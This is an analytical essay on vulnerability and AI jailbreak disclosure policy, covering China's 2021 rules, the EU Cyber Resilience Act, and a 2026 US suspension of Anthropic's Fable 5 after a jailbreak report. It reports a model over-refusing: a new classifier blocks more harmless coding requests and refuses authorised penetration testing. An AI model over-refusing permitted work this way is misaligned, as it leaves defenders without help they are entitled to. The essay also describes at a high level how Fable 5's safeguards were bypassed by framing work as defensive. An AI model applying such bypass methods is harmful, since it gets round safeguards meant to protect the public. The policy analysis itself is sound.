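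The industry ministry, the police ministry and the internet regulator issued the rules together. The official aim is defensive. *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021) summarises it as getting flaws "patched and reasonably released in a timely manner" and helping users protect themselves. Many foreign analysts suspect the government also wants a supply of unpatched flaws for espionage.

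### What the rules require

*Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, by the lawyers Duan and Xie (2021), sets out each group's duties. Makers of hardware and software must keep a channel open for reports, check each reported flaw at once, repair it promptly and tell users what to do. They must also report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it, even if they have no fix. Network operators must also accept reports and make repairs.

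Anyone who looks for, collects or publishes flaws must follow these rules:

- They may not publish a flaw before its maker has acted to repair it. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must assess the flaw jointly with the maker and report to the industry and police ministries, which then handle publication.
- When they publish a flaw, they must publish a remedy or precaution with it.
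- They may not publish details of flaws in networks and equipment that operators are currently using.
- They may not deliberately exaggerate the danger of a flaw.
- They may not publish or supply tools made specifically for attacks that exploit flaws.
- They may not give unpublished information to any foreign person or organisation except the maker.
- During major national events, they need the police ministry's approval to publish.

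The rules encourage, but do not require, outside researchers to report flaws to makers and to government databases. Foreign accounts often get this wrong. Schneier's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) says that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before its maker has a fix.) Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* says the rules prohibit disclosure to foreign entities, but omits the exception for makers, which Schneier mentions. The error about reporting to the government matters less in practice, because once a researcher tells a maker, the maker has two days to report the flaw to the government.

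Suppose Ines lived in Shanghai and the rules treated her jailbreak as a vulnerability, though it is uncertain that they would. She could send Corvid her full report even if Corvid were American, but she could not ask a colleague in London to check it. After Corvid fixed the weakness, she could describe it and suggest precautions, but posting the full prompts might still break the rule on attack tools. If Corvid ignored her, she might never be able to publish, because the rules set no deadline and early publication depends on the maker's cooperation.

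The ban on exaggeration could also cause Ines trouble. Researchers and developers often disagree about how serious a jailbreak is, and an official who accepted Corvid's lower rating might conclude that she had exaggerated.

### Penalties and the 2026 amendment

The regulations have not changed since 2021, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). But their penalties come from China's Cybersecurity Law, and the legislature raised several of those from 1 January 2026. The table compares the 2021 penalties with those in CSET's translation of the amended law, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

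| Breach by a company | Highest fine in 2021 | Highest fine since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to repair or report a flaw in its product | 500,000 yuan | 10 million yuan |
| Publishing a flaw unlawfully | 100,000 yuan | 10 million yuan |
| Supplying attack tools | 1 million yuan | 1 million yuan |

The fine of ten million yuan, about $1.5 million, applies only when a violation has exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. The maximum is two million yuan for lesser but still severe consequences, such as a large-scale data leak, and one million for other serious cases of unlawful publication. Officials can also close websites and revoke business licences. In 2021 they could fine a publisher only if it refused to correct the violation or had caused serious harm, but now they can impose a smaller fine immediately.

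An individual who supplies attack tools faces up to 15 days in detention, even if the conduct is not a crime, and then a five-year ban from key jobs in network security. The distinction between describing a flaw and distributing a tool, which American courts left vague, therefore matters a great deal to Chinese researchers.

### Alibaba and Log4j

The best-known use of the rules came within four months. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company reported a severe flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit whose volunteers maintain it. Log4j is a free component that programs worldwide use to keep records of their activity. Apache published a fix about two weeks later, after attackers had begun using the flaw.

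The engineer had followed normal practice for coordinated disclosure, and the rules expressly allow reports to a foreign maker. But Alibaba had not told the industry ministry, which learned of the flaw from others on 9 December. Later that month the ministry suspended Alibaba from an information-sharing partnership on security threats for six months. Alibaba said it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve.

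It is unclear which duty Alibaba broke. The two-day deadline applies to makers, and Alibaba did not make Log4j, although it may have used the component in its own products. In *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) infer from the case that researchers must apparently also report flaws in other companies' code. The ministry may instead have been holding Alibaba to its obligations as a partner. Suspending a partner was a mild penalty, but it warned other Chinese companies that they could lose the ministry's goodwill if they reported a flaw only to the software's maker.

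If Alibaba had told the ministry within two days, officials could have started protecting Chinese networks well before the fix came out. They would also have known for nearly two weeks how to break into a vast number of foreign computers, and the rules would not have required them to warn anyone abroad.

### Whether Chinese researchers stopped reporting

Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich calculated in War on the Rocks that Chinese researchers supplied 27 per cent of all the vulnerabilities reported to Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android between 2017 and 2023. If they reported far fewer, many flaws in Western products would go unrepaired.

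Stewart Scott and his colleagues at the Atlantic Council checked whether Chinese companies reported fewer flaws after the rules. They counted how often Apple, Microsoft, Red Hat, VMware and F5 publicly credited Chinese companies for reporting flaws before and after the rules. SC Media's *Stats say Chinese researchers are not deterred by China's vulnerability law* reports that they found very little change overall. Credits from Apple and Red Hat generally rose, while VMware and F5 credited no Chinese companies in either period. Microsoft's credits fell from 59 in one month to 11 in the next, around the time the government announced the rules.

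The rules probably didn't cause Microsoft's fall. Researchers commonly give a maker 30 to 90 days to fix a flaw, so most of the flaws Microsoft patched that month had probably reached it before the announcement. Scott also thought it might be too early to detect an effect. His count was ready by August 2022, less than a year after the rules took effect, and the thank-you notes don't show when each report arrived.

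Other changes make the cause harder to isolate. In 2017 China stopped its researchers from travelling to foreign hacking contests, where they had been winning large prizes for flaws that the makers then repaired. Cary and Del Rosso also note earlier Atlantic Council research that found American sanctions on particular Chinese companies sharply reduced those companies' reports. According to Lawfare's summary, Benincasa's *From Vegas to Chengdu* (2024) finds that China's recent efforts to discover flaws rely heavily on "a handful" of researchers. If two or three of them changed jobs, the totals could shift as much as they would under a new law.

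According to Mosk's more recent figures, the number of independent researchers credited with finding flaws in Chinese products rose from about 29 a month in 2024 to 57 a month between April and September 2026. Bodies outside the makers' control registered 61 per cent of the flaws published in those six months, so people can still publish without a Chinese maker's help. But the rules do not bind researchers outside China, and Mosk's count does not separate them from researchers inside the country. His data also start more than two years after the rules took effect. They show that independent research on Chinese products is growing, but not how much more there would have been without the rules.

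The evidence of lost publication is stronger for industrial equipment, such as the controllers in factories and power stations. CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team, runs a public database that listed a few hundred industrial flaws a year from 2018 to 2020. Cary and Del Rosso found only ten for 2022. They think the team was probably waiting for patches before publishing, as the rules require. But makers would normally have released patches during the year, allowing the flaws to be listed, so Cary and Del Rosso suspect that the ministry was not passing reports on to the makers. One anonymous foreign company told them that it reported flaws in its own products to the ministry but got no reports in return, and that reports from China had fallen significantly. This account fits the figures, though it comes from a single company.

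### Where the reports go

The ministry does not publish the flaws it receives, but the rules require it to share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, which distributes reports to selected partners through its database. Cary and Del Rosso found that these partners included the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and a contractor for the Chinese army linked to the theft of data from an American health insurer. A maker that reports an unrepaired flaw may therefore be informing professional hackers who break into foreign computers.

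State security also has its own database, CNNVD. Makers send their two-day reports to the industry ministry, although *China* (2024), a report by the French security company Intrinsec, says they must send them to CNNVD. CNNVD relies on private companies that agree to supply it with flaws. There were 15 such companies in 2016 and 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso multiplied the number of companies at each membership level by the minimum supply for that level, and concluded that the companies provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 critical ones. These are the numbers the companies are supposed to deliver, and nobody outside can check whether they do. The arrangement also predates the 2021 rules, so abolishing the two-day report would not end it.

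There is evidence that state security has used flaws from this database. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates and found that CNNVD tended to delay publishing serious flaws, probably so that government hackers could use them first. Intrinsec noticed a similar delay in 2024. A maker announced a critical flaw in its product on 9 February, but CNNVD took more than thirteen days to publish it and then backdated the entry, though a single late entry could be an accident. Intrinsec also treats CNNVD's request for working attack code as a sign of bad intent. This is less persuasive, because makers often request such code to confirm that a flaw is real.

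Leaked documents point to a Chinese hacking contest, the Tianfu Cup, as another source of flaws for government hackers. In 2024 someone posted internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that did hacking for the state. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the files include a chat about asking the police ministry for unrepaired flaws that contestants had demonstrated at the Cup. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council, who studied the logs, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The chat is rare direct evidence of government hackers seeking researchers' findings, but it concerns a contest, not the reports that makers had to file.

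Microsoft made the strongest claim about the rules. Its *Digital Defense Report 2022* said that Chinese state groups were using more zero-days, and that this was "likely" a result of the new reporting duty. Microsoft sees attacks on a huge number of computers, so it is probably right about the increase, but the cause is much less certain. Cary and Del Rosso, who share Microsoft's suspicion, point out that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. Chinese hackers had also exploited several previously unknown flaws in Microsoft's email software early in 2021, before the rules existed. To show that the rules were responsible, someone would have to trace a particular flaw from a maker's compulsory report to a later attack, and neither Microsoft nor the Atlantic Council has published such a case.

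Article 32 of China's Cybersecurity Law allows officials to use information they obtain through security work "solely for the needs of safeguarding cybersecurity", and those who break the rule face disciplinary action. But an intelligence service could describe spying on a foreign rival as safeguarding China's security, and outsiders cannot find out how it used a vulnerability report.

The system may also have defensive benefits. If Chinese security companies can read the ministry's reports, they can program their products to detect attacks on a flaw before the software's maker has a patch. Cary and Del Rosso say this would be a significant advantage over the American system, where security companies often learn of a flaw only when it is published or when someone uses it to attack a customer. They could not confirm that the Chinese companies have this access. The ministry also offers to help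 makers of mobile apps fix flaws, and many of them probably need the help.

### The European Union's alternative

Since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers to report flaws to public authorities. A maker that learns of an attack exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Its final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure law, lists all three deadlines.

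| | China's 2021 rules | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that makers must report | All flaws in their products | Flaws that attackers are already exploiting |
| First deadline | Two days | 24 hours |
| Recipient | Industry ministry, which shares reports with the police ministry and CNCERT/CC | National computer emergency teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Publication by researchers | Forbidden before the maker acts, with few exceptions | Not restricted by the Act |

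A researcher in Berlin can therefore publish a flaw at any time without breaking the Act, although other laws may apply to her. Under the Act, she keeps her bargaining power with the maker, and the authorities get early notice of the flaws doing the most harm.

The narrower duty also produces a less dangerous collection of flaws. Every flaw that a European maker must report is already known to at least one attacker, so a thief would gain less from the reports than from a collection of unexploited flaws. Other attackers could still learn from the stolen reports. While the EU was debating the law in 2023, more than fifty security experts warned in an open letter that governments might misuse the reports or lose them to hackers. The final text lets the authority that first receives a report delay passing it on when there are good security reasons.

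China and the EU agree that makers should be easy to contact, and many companies have become easier to contact without being forced to. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026) found that 37 of the 40 companies in Germany's main share index now offer a disclosure programme or a published security contact, including ten programmes and 25 contact files that did not exist in 2023. Part of the increase may be due to the researchers' own earlier messages to the companies, and most of it came before the Act's reporting duties began. A duty to answer reports would have helped Barton-Cooper, who got only an automated reply when he sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, without restricting anyone's speech.

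### A government inbox for jailbreaks

Any compulsory database of unrepaired flaws gathers in one place flaws that attackers would otherwise have to find one by one. The government that owns it may be tempted to exploit them, and foreign spies have a strong reason to break in. Cary and Del Rosso advise the United States against building a shared database like China's partly for this reason. Even an agency that specialises in secrecy can lose such a collection. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published attack tools taken from the NSA, and criminals and foreign governments soon used them against hospitals and companies around the world.

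A government store of jailbreaks could be worse in some respects than a store of software flaws. A thief who steals a report of a software flaw often needs skill to turn it into an attack, and the flaw is much less useful once users install a patch. A universal jailbreak needs no further work, so the thief could paste it into Corvid's model immediately. If Corvid needed six months to repair the underlying weakness, a two-day reporting rule would leave working jailbreaks in the government's files for nearly all that time.

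A government has less reason to exploit jailbreaks of its own country's models, since it can often ask the developer for a version with fewer safeguards. It would have strong reason to keep jailbreaks of foreign models for its own use. Foreign developers would therefore worry if an intelligence agency collected jailbreak reports, and researchers who wanted those developers' models fixed might avoid reporting to it.

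Much of the danger comes from storing the prompts. Corvid could tell an agency that a universal jailbreak exists, which tasks it unblocks and when a repair is due, but keep the prompts on its own computers. The agency could then warn the public or press Corvid to hurry, and a thief who broke into the agency's systems would learn little useful. But the agency could not check Corvid's account or find out whether the same prompts worked on a rival's model unless it had them briefly. Ideally, a testing body with no role in espionage would hold them and have a duty to delete them afterwards. The same choice arises for the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that the White House ordered in June 2026 and for Anthropic's promises about reporting jailbreaks.

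## The Fable 5 jailbreak report of June 2026

Anthropic made those promises after an unpublished report about one of its models, Claude Fable 5, led the US government to block foreigners from using the model. Nobody had posted a jailbreak online. Officials did not restrict what the report's writers could say, but a prominent jailbreaker later said he kept a finding to himself because he feared "more model bans."

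### The export-control order

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, expecting that people would find jailbreaks. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company tried to ensure that any jailbreak would either unblock very little or take a lot of resources to find. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and study attacks. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

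At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order may also have shut out some of the foreign employees who would normally repair the safeguards.

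On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a stricter classifier.

### The disputed finding

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and officials at first described the evidence to Anthropic only orally. Anthropic had to infer which report had prompted the order.

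Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. It ran the same tasks on weaker models and found that many of them could identify the same flaws. These included its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that American export controls on Fable 5 could not restrict. Every model it tried, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit.

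This comparison shows that the flaws in the report were easy to find, but it does not by itself show that the technique would have failed on harder ones. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 underneath its safeguards, so an official could reasonably have worried that the technique might also release abilities available only in Mythos. Anthropic says it exposed none of them. But by 12 June Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and it would have stayed on sale while the government waited for a full investigation.

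That argument would justify urgent testing more easily than an immediate recall. The Commerce Department has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the original safeguards that had prompted the department's emergency order and the new ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar control on intrusion software, gave the only detailed account by an outsider. Anthropic had privately sent her the report for her opinion, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers tested the models on open-source programs with publicly known flaws and on new programs in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct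 request to look for security problems but helped with closely related defensive work. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing repairs.

Moussouris concludes that this did not bypass the safeguards, because defenders have to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. Her "scripts that test the patches" and Anthropic's "code demonstrating how the relevant vulnerability could be exploited" are probably the same thing. To show that a patch works, a script has to attempt the attack the patch should stop, so anyone who has the script can also run it against an unpatched computer. Whether that makes the script dangerous depends on how hard it would have been to get elsewhere, and Anthropic's evidence suggests it would have been easy.

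Moussouris was not neutral, since Anthropic chose her, she runs a company that advises on handling vulnerabilities, and she had criticised broad export controls for years. But she was also publicly contradicting the Commerce Department, which she advises as a member of a technical committee. Her account of the test material is specific enough that publishing the report would quickly expose any mistake she made.

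Moussouris and other security professionals signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls and have the analysis behind them re-examined. The other signatories had not read the report. Moussouris says this shows how strongly they felt, since they were willing to stake their reputations on the view that no such paper could justify the harm to defenders. It also means they might well have signed the same letter about a much more serious jailbreak. The letter is good evidence that defenders valued the model, but it doesn't show what the Amazon researchers had found.

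### An order against the model

The 1933 Act punishes the person who publishes a secret and does nothing about the weak code. The order of June 2026 instead took the model away from its users and did not forbid anyone to describe the flaw. Moussouris discussed the report on her company's website while the controls were in force.

The public still had very little evidence, and could only choose whether to trust a company that wanted its product back, an expert the company had consulted, or a government whose letter had not explained its decision. If the report had been public, any researcher with an OpenAI account could have checked within a day whether GPT-5.5 found the same flaws. Hundreds of such checks would have persuaded officials more than Anthropic's word did, and might have ended the shutdown sooner.

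Publishing the report would have been risky, however, because nobody could be sure the technique was harmless without thorough testing. It would have been safer to give the report to several independent laboratories in confidence, let them try the technique on Fable 5 and its rivals, and publish their conclusions without the prompts. The government could have done this over a weekend. By contrast, when AI companies withheld their findings about encryption in December, Britain's cyber agency at least confirmed that the discovery was valid.

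Anthropic also objected to the standard that the order seemed to set. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, so recalling models on this ground would stop nearly all new releases. The AI Security Institute found that it could bypass every system it examined, which supports this argument. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a law that set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

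The precedent gives researchers a reason to hesitate before privately reporting a modest flaw. They normally expect the maker to repair it, but after June 2026 they also had to consider whether officials might hear of the report and withdraw the product from all its users, including those who relied on it for defence.

### The cost of the repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. The figure applies to the technique in the report, and a new variation might get past the classifier more often.

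The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic admitted this in the same announcement but did not say how much more often, so outsiders can't judge whether the fix justified blocking more harmless requests.

Some false alarms are hard to avoid because of where Anthropic wants to draw the line. Its later account of the safeguards sorts requests about cybersecurity into four groups:

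| Group | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power station | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, building exploits, finding flaws that other available models cannot | Blocked until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Often allowed, but a large share blocked as a safety margin |
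| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, responding to an attack | Allowed, apart from false alarms |

In this scheme, Anthropic treats the search for a flaw as less dangerous if other models could find it too. But when a programmer submits a file, nobody may yet know whether it contains a flaw, let alone one that only Fable 5 could detect. The classifier has to assess the request without that information, and Anthropic prefers it to err on the side of caution. Anthropic also has to move the boundary between more and less dangerous searches whenever a competitor releases a better model.

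Professional testers lose more than programmers do. A hospital may hire someone to break into its network and report the weaknesses, but Fable 5 is meant to refuse that work even if the hospital has authorised it, because Anthropic cannot yet verify whether a request comes from a tester or a criminal.

Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour in the report could not "meaningfully be fixed", and that any attempt to fix it would make the model less useful for defence. She argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that events proved her right, but she was only partly right, because Anthropic blocked the technique. Her complaint about the effect on defenders is better founded. She points out that organisations with the fewest security staff need the most help from a model, and that most of them will never qualify for Mythos 5.

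When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. But in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the weaker models that found all the flaws described in the Amazon report and wrote the same demonstration. If those tests were sound, the switch to Opus 4.8 would make little difference to an attacker using the reported technique on the same flaws, or to a defender doing similar work. The new classifier matters more for difficult work, where it may stop an attacker from extending the technique but may also deny a defender the better model.

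Moussouris also warned that every American developer would now adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid an order of its own. FAR.AI's results from late July suggest that the pressure had not yet made every American model hard to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It did not measure refusals of harmless requests, so some of these models may also have frustrated defenders by refusing legitimate work.

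### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Developers did not know which findings to fix first, and governments did not know when to step in. Anthropic began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below.

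Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do as much | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
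| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The first axis concerns skill in hacking, and the third concerns skill in using AI models. A jailbreak that greatly helps an expert hacker but takes weeks of careful prompting scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker needs the expertise to pick out the answers that work.

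Suppose Ines's jailbreak of Corvid's model gives expert help with hacking, works on many kinds of target and usually succeeds at once. Call her first three scores c, b and w, and call the highest possible score for discoverability D. If Corvid trusts her and she tells nobody else, her total is:

c + b + w + 0

If she then posts the full prompts, it becomes:

c + b + w + D

The model and the prompts are the same in both cases. Publication alone adds D to the total, which may raise the jailbreak to a higher level. Assessors may raise the level set by the total but may not lower it.

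If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and it gets CJS-0, however widely it has been published. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, and help with a simple attack found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

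On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would also belong at or near the bottom of the scale. It might be rated "informational" even though it led to the recall of a model available to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic drafted the scale and benefits from a low rating, so it could hardly expect the government to accept the rating without checking the comparison with weaker models. The scale would still have helped in June, because officials using it would have had to ask what an attacker gained from the jailbreak before deciding how to respond.

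The capability gain can also shrink with time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, the Log4j flaw that Alibaba's engineer reported in 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been severe. The same behaviour today gets CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. A secret jailbreak may therefore become harmless without being fixed, once other tools can do the same thing. A drawback is that one careless developer could lower the ratings for jailbreaks of everyone else's models. If assessors treat a powerful model with weak safeguards as an existing tool, a jailbreak of a well-protected competitor adds little to what attackers already have.

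The discoverability score is the most troublesome. If Ines keeps an easy jailbreak confidential, it could fit the descriptions of both a zero, because a trusted reporter is keeping quiet, and a full score, because anyone could find it. Assessors would have to guess how likely someone else is to find the jailbreak and decide whether Ines is trustworthy. If Corvid decides who is trustworthy, it can rate a jailbreak from a researcher it gets on with lower than the same jailbreak from a stranger.

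Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two decades of scoring software flaws. The best-known system, CVSS, gives each flaw a base score that stays the same whether or not anyone has published an attack. A separate system, EPSS, estimates how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. Anthropic's total combines the two kinds of judgement, which helps an engineer decide what to repair first, since a public jailbreak is more urgent than a secret one. But a judge who wanted to know how dangerous Ines's finding was when she decided to publish it would have to use only the first three scores, because the full total would already include the effect of her decision.

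The industry has not settled on a standard for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its system would grade jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. In late November Anthropic was still calling its scale an early draft.

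### What Anthropic promised the government

When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give designated officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to assign staff to help test them. It would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify the government, and share the new safeguards it built in response so that officials could test them. It would take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that the White House had ordered on 2 June, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals were using to cripple a power grid, it would begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

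Earlier government access may not prevent another dispute, since the government had already helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before the release. Prompt notice from the company is probably more useful. In June, officials learned of the Amazon report and acted before they and Anthropic had examined the evidence together. A company that reports a jailbreak to the government can explain what it unblocks, compare it with other models and say when a fix will be ready.

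Anthropic did not say whether it would hand over the prompts. If it does, sending them to CAISI's testers would be safer than sending them to a clearinghouse shared by many agencies.

These commitments are voluntary and bind only Anthropic. The company said it wanted strong regulation to make such rules mandatory for every leading developer. Until that happens, the government may learn of a jailbreak of one company's model within days, while a report about another company's model goes unread.

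### Reporting a jailbreak after June

Anthropic also opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that manages reporting programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its terms as markedly more transparent than usual. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and may report a jailbreak to other developers whose models it affects.

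Anthropic's programme for chemical and biological jailbreaks, by contrast, imposes secrecy even after a repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast to outside pressure rather than to any difference in risk. After the government's order, Anthropic badly needed to show that it handled cyber jailbreaks credibly. This explanation fits the timing, though Anthropic may also believe that instructions for a biological weapon would do more lasting damage than a software exploit, which a patch can stop.

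The new channel pays nothing. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic itself has argued that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher may be tempted to sell a jailbreak on the black market. Its two programmes offer either payment or freedom to publish, but someone who has spent months on a universal jailbreak might reasonably want both.

Much depends on whether a researcher can publish when the company objects. If Ines found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and could publish it after a reasonable time even without Anthropic's agreement, she would have the leverage of ordinary coordinated disclosure. If she needed Anthropic's consent, the arrangement would be closer to the non-disclosure agreement it was supposed to replace.

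In July the researcher known as Pliny, who had made his name by posting jailbreaks of new models, announced that he was withholding a universal jailbreak, saying he feared "more model bans". There is only his word that he had one, and he could not prove it publicly without revealing at least part of it. FAR.AI found that Fable 5's safeguards held that month, but this does not refute him, because GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards held in the same tests. By early August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

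If Pliny was telling the truth, his silence did what supporters of a publication ban want, without a ban, by keeping a dangerous technique from people who might have copied it. But he stayed silent because he worried about what the government would do to the model, not about attackers. That worry applies just as much to a harmless jailbreak as to a dangerous one, and it could be even stronger for a researcher who likes the model and uses it every day.

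Reporting a jailbreak privately may not remove a researcher's fear of prompting another order. Anthropic's new channel lets researchers tell the company without telling the public, but the company has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. A researcher may conclude that a report to Anthropic will also reach the officials who might issue an order. Researchers could trust this arrangement more easily if the government said in advance how severe a jailbreak must be before it will restrict a model, and gave the developer a fixed time to repair anything less serious.

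## What publication does for attackers and for repair

Pliny's silence protected people only if attackers would have used his jailbreak and could not have found it, or an equally good one, themselves. Evidence on jailbreaks is scarce, but researchers have spent more than a decade measuring the effects of publishing flaws in ordinary software. Publication attracts attackers quickly and also speeds repair. Secrecy works best when nobody else is likely to find the flaw soon, and AI seems to be making that situation less common.

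### Attacks before and after disclosure

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş of Symantec examined records from 11 million computers that ran the company's antivirus software. They checked whether malicious files that exploited known flaws had reached those computers before the flaws became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously recognised as zero-days. These attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure.

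Before a flaw became public, most attacks on it hit few computers, so secrecy protected almost everyone except the original targets. After disclosure, the number of attacks increased by a factor of 2 to 100,000. The study covers only flaws that somebody exploited, so it cannot show how many secret flaws stayed harmless. Some of the increase may also reflect better detection, since an attack is easier to recognise once the flaw is public.

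### How quickly attackers use public exploit code

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that, for flaws with public exploit code, 88 per cent of the exploitation it saw from January to June 2026 took place within 48 hours of the code's release. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports that by November the company's figure was 91 per cent of such flaws, with the fastest attack after 35 minutes.

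Comparisons with earlier years are risky. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) notes that previous editions of CrowdStrike's report counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, while the 2026 edition adds automated attacks, which are probably faster. Early activity can also look worse than it is. After a researcher released exploit code for a Linux flaw on 29 April, CrowdStrike saw widespread use the next day, but about 94 per cent of the events in the first 24 hours were tests based on the public code. However, it also detected a hacking group linked to Belarus within about 20 hours.

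Other measurements begin when the flaw becomes public, whether or not anyone has released exploit code. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) uses attack data from servers that run the company's software. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from the security company Rapid7. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a study by NIST and two universities, uses the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws.

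| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Exploitation of flaws with public exploit code, first half of 2026 | 88% within 48 hours of the code's release |
| CrowdSec | 332 exploited flaws, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 36% attacked within a day of publication, 63% within a week |
| Rapid7, via Pogorelec | Exploitation, in its report for the third quarter of 2026 | 71% began within a week of disclosure |
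| Lbath and colleagues | Flaws that entered the catalogue within 90 days of publication, 2022 to 2026 | Median of 2 to 5 days in every year |

These figures leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody attacked. Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Monthly disclosures rose from about 5,000 to more than 10,000 over that period, so attackers used well under 1% of the disclosed flaws. Publishing a typical flaw probably causes no attack, but if attackers do want it, users may have only a day or two to react.

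It is less clear that AI has made attackers faster. Mandiant, a security company cited by Lbath and colleagues, estimates that the average time from patch to first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. Its estimate for 2025 is minus seven days, meaning attacks typically began before the patch. But the government catalogue shows no trend since 2022, and public exploit code appeared slightly later in 2026 than in previous years. Attackers may not yet be using AI widely, or they may be using it in ways the catalogue misses.

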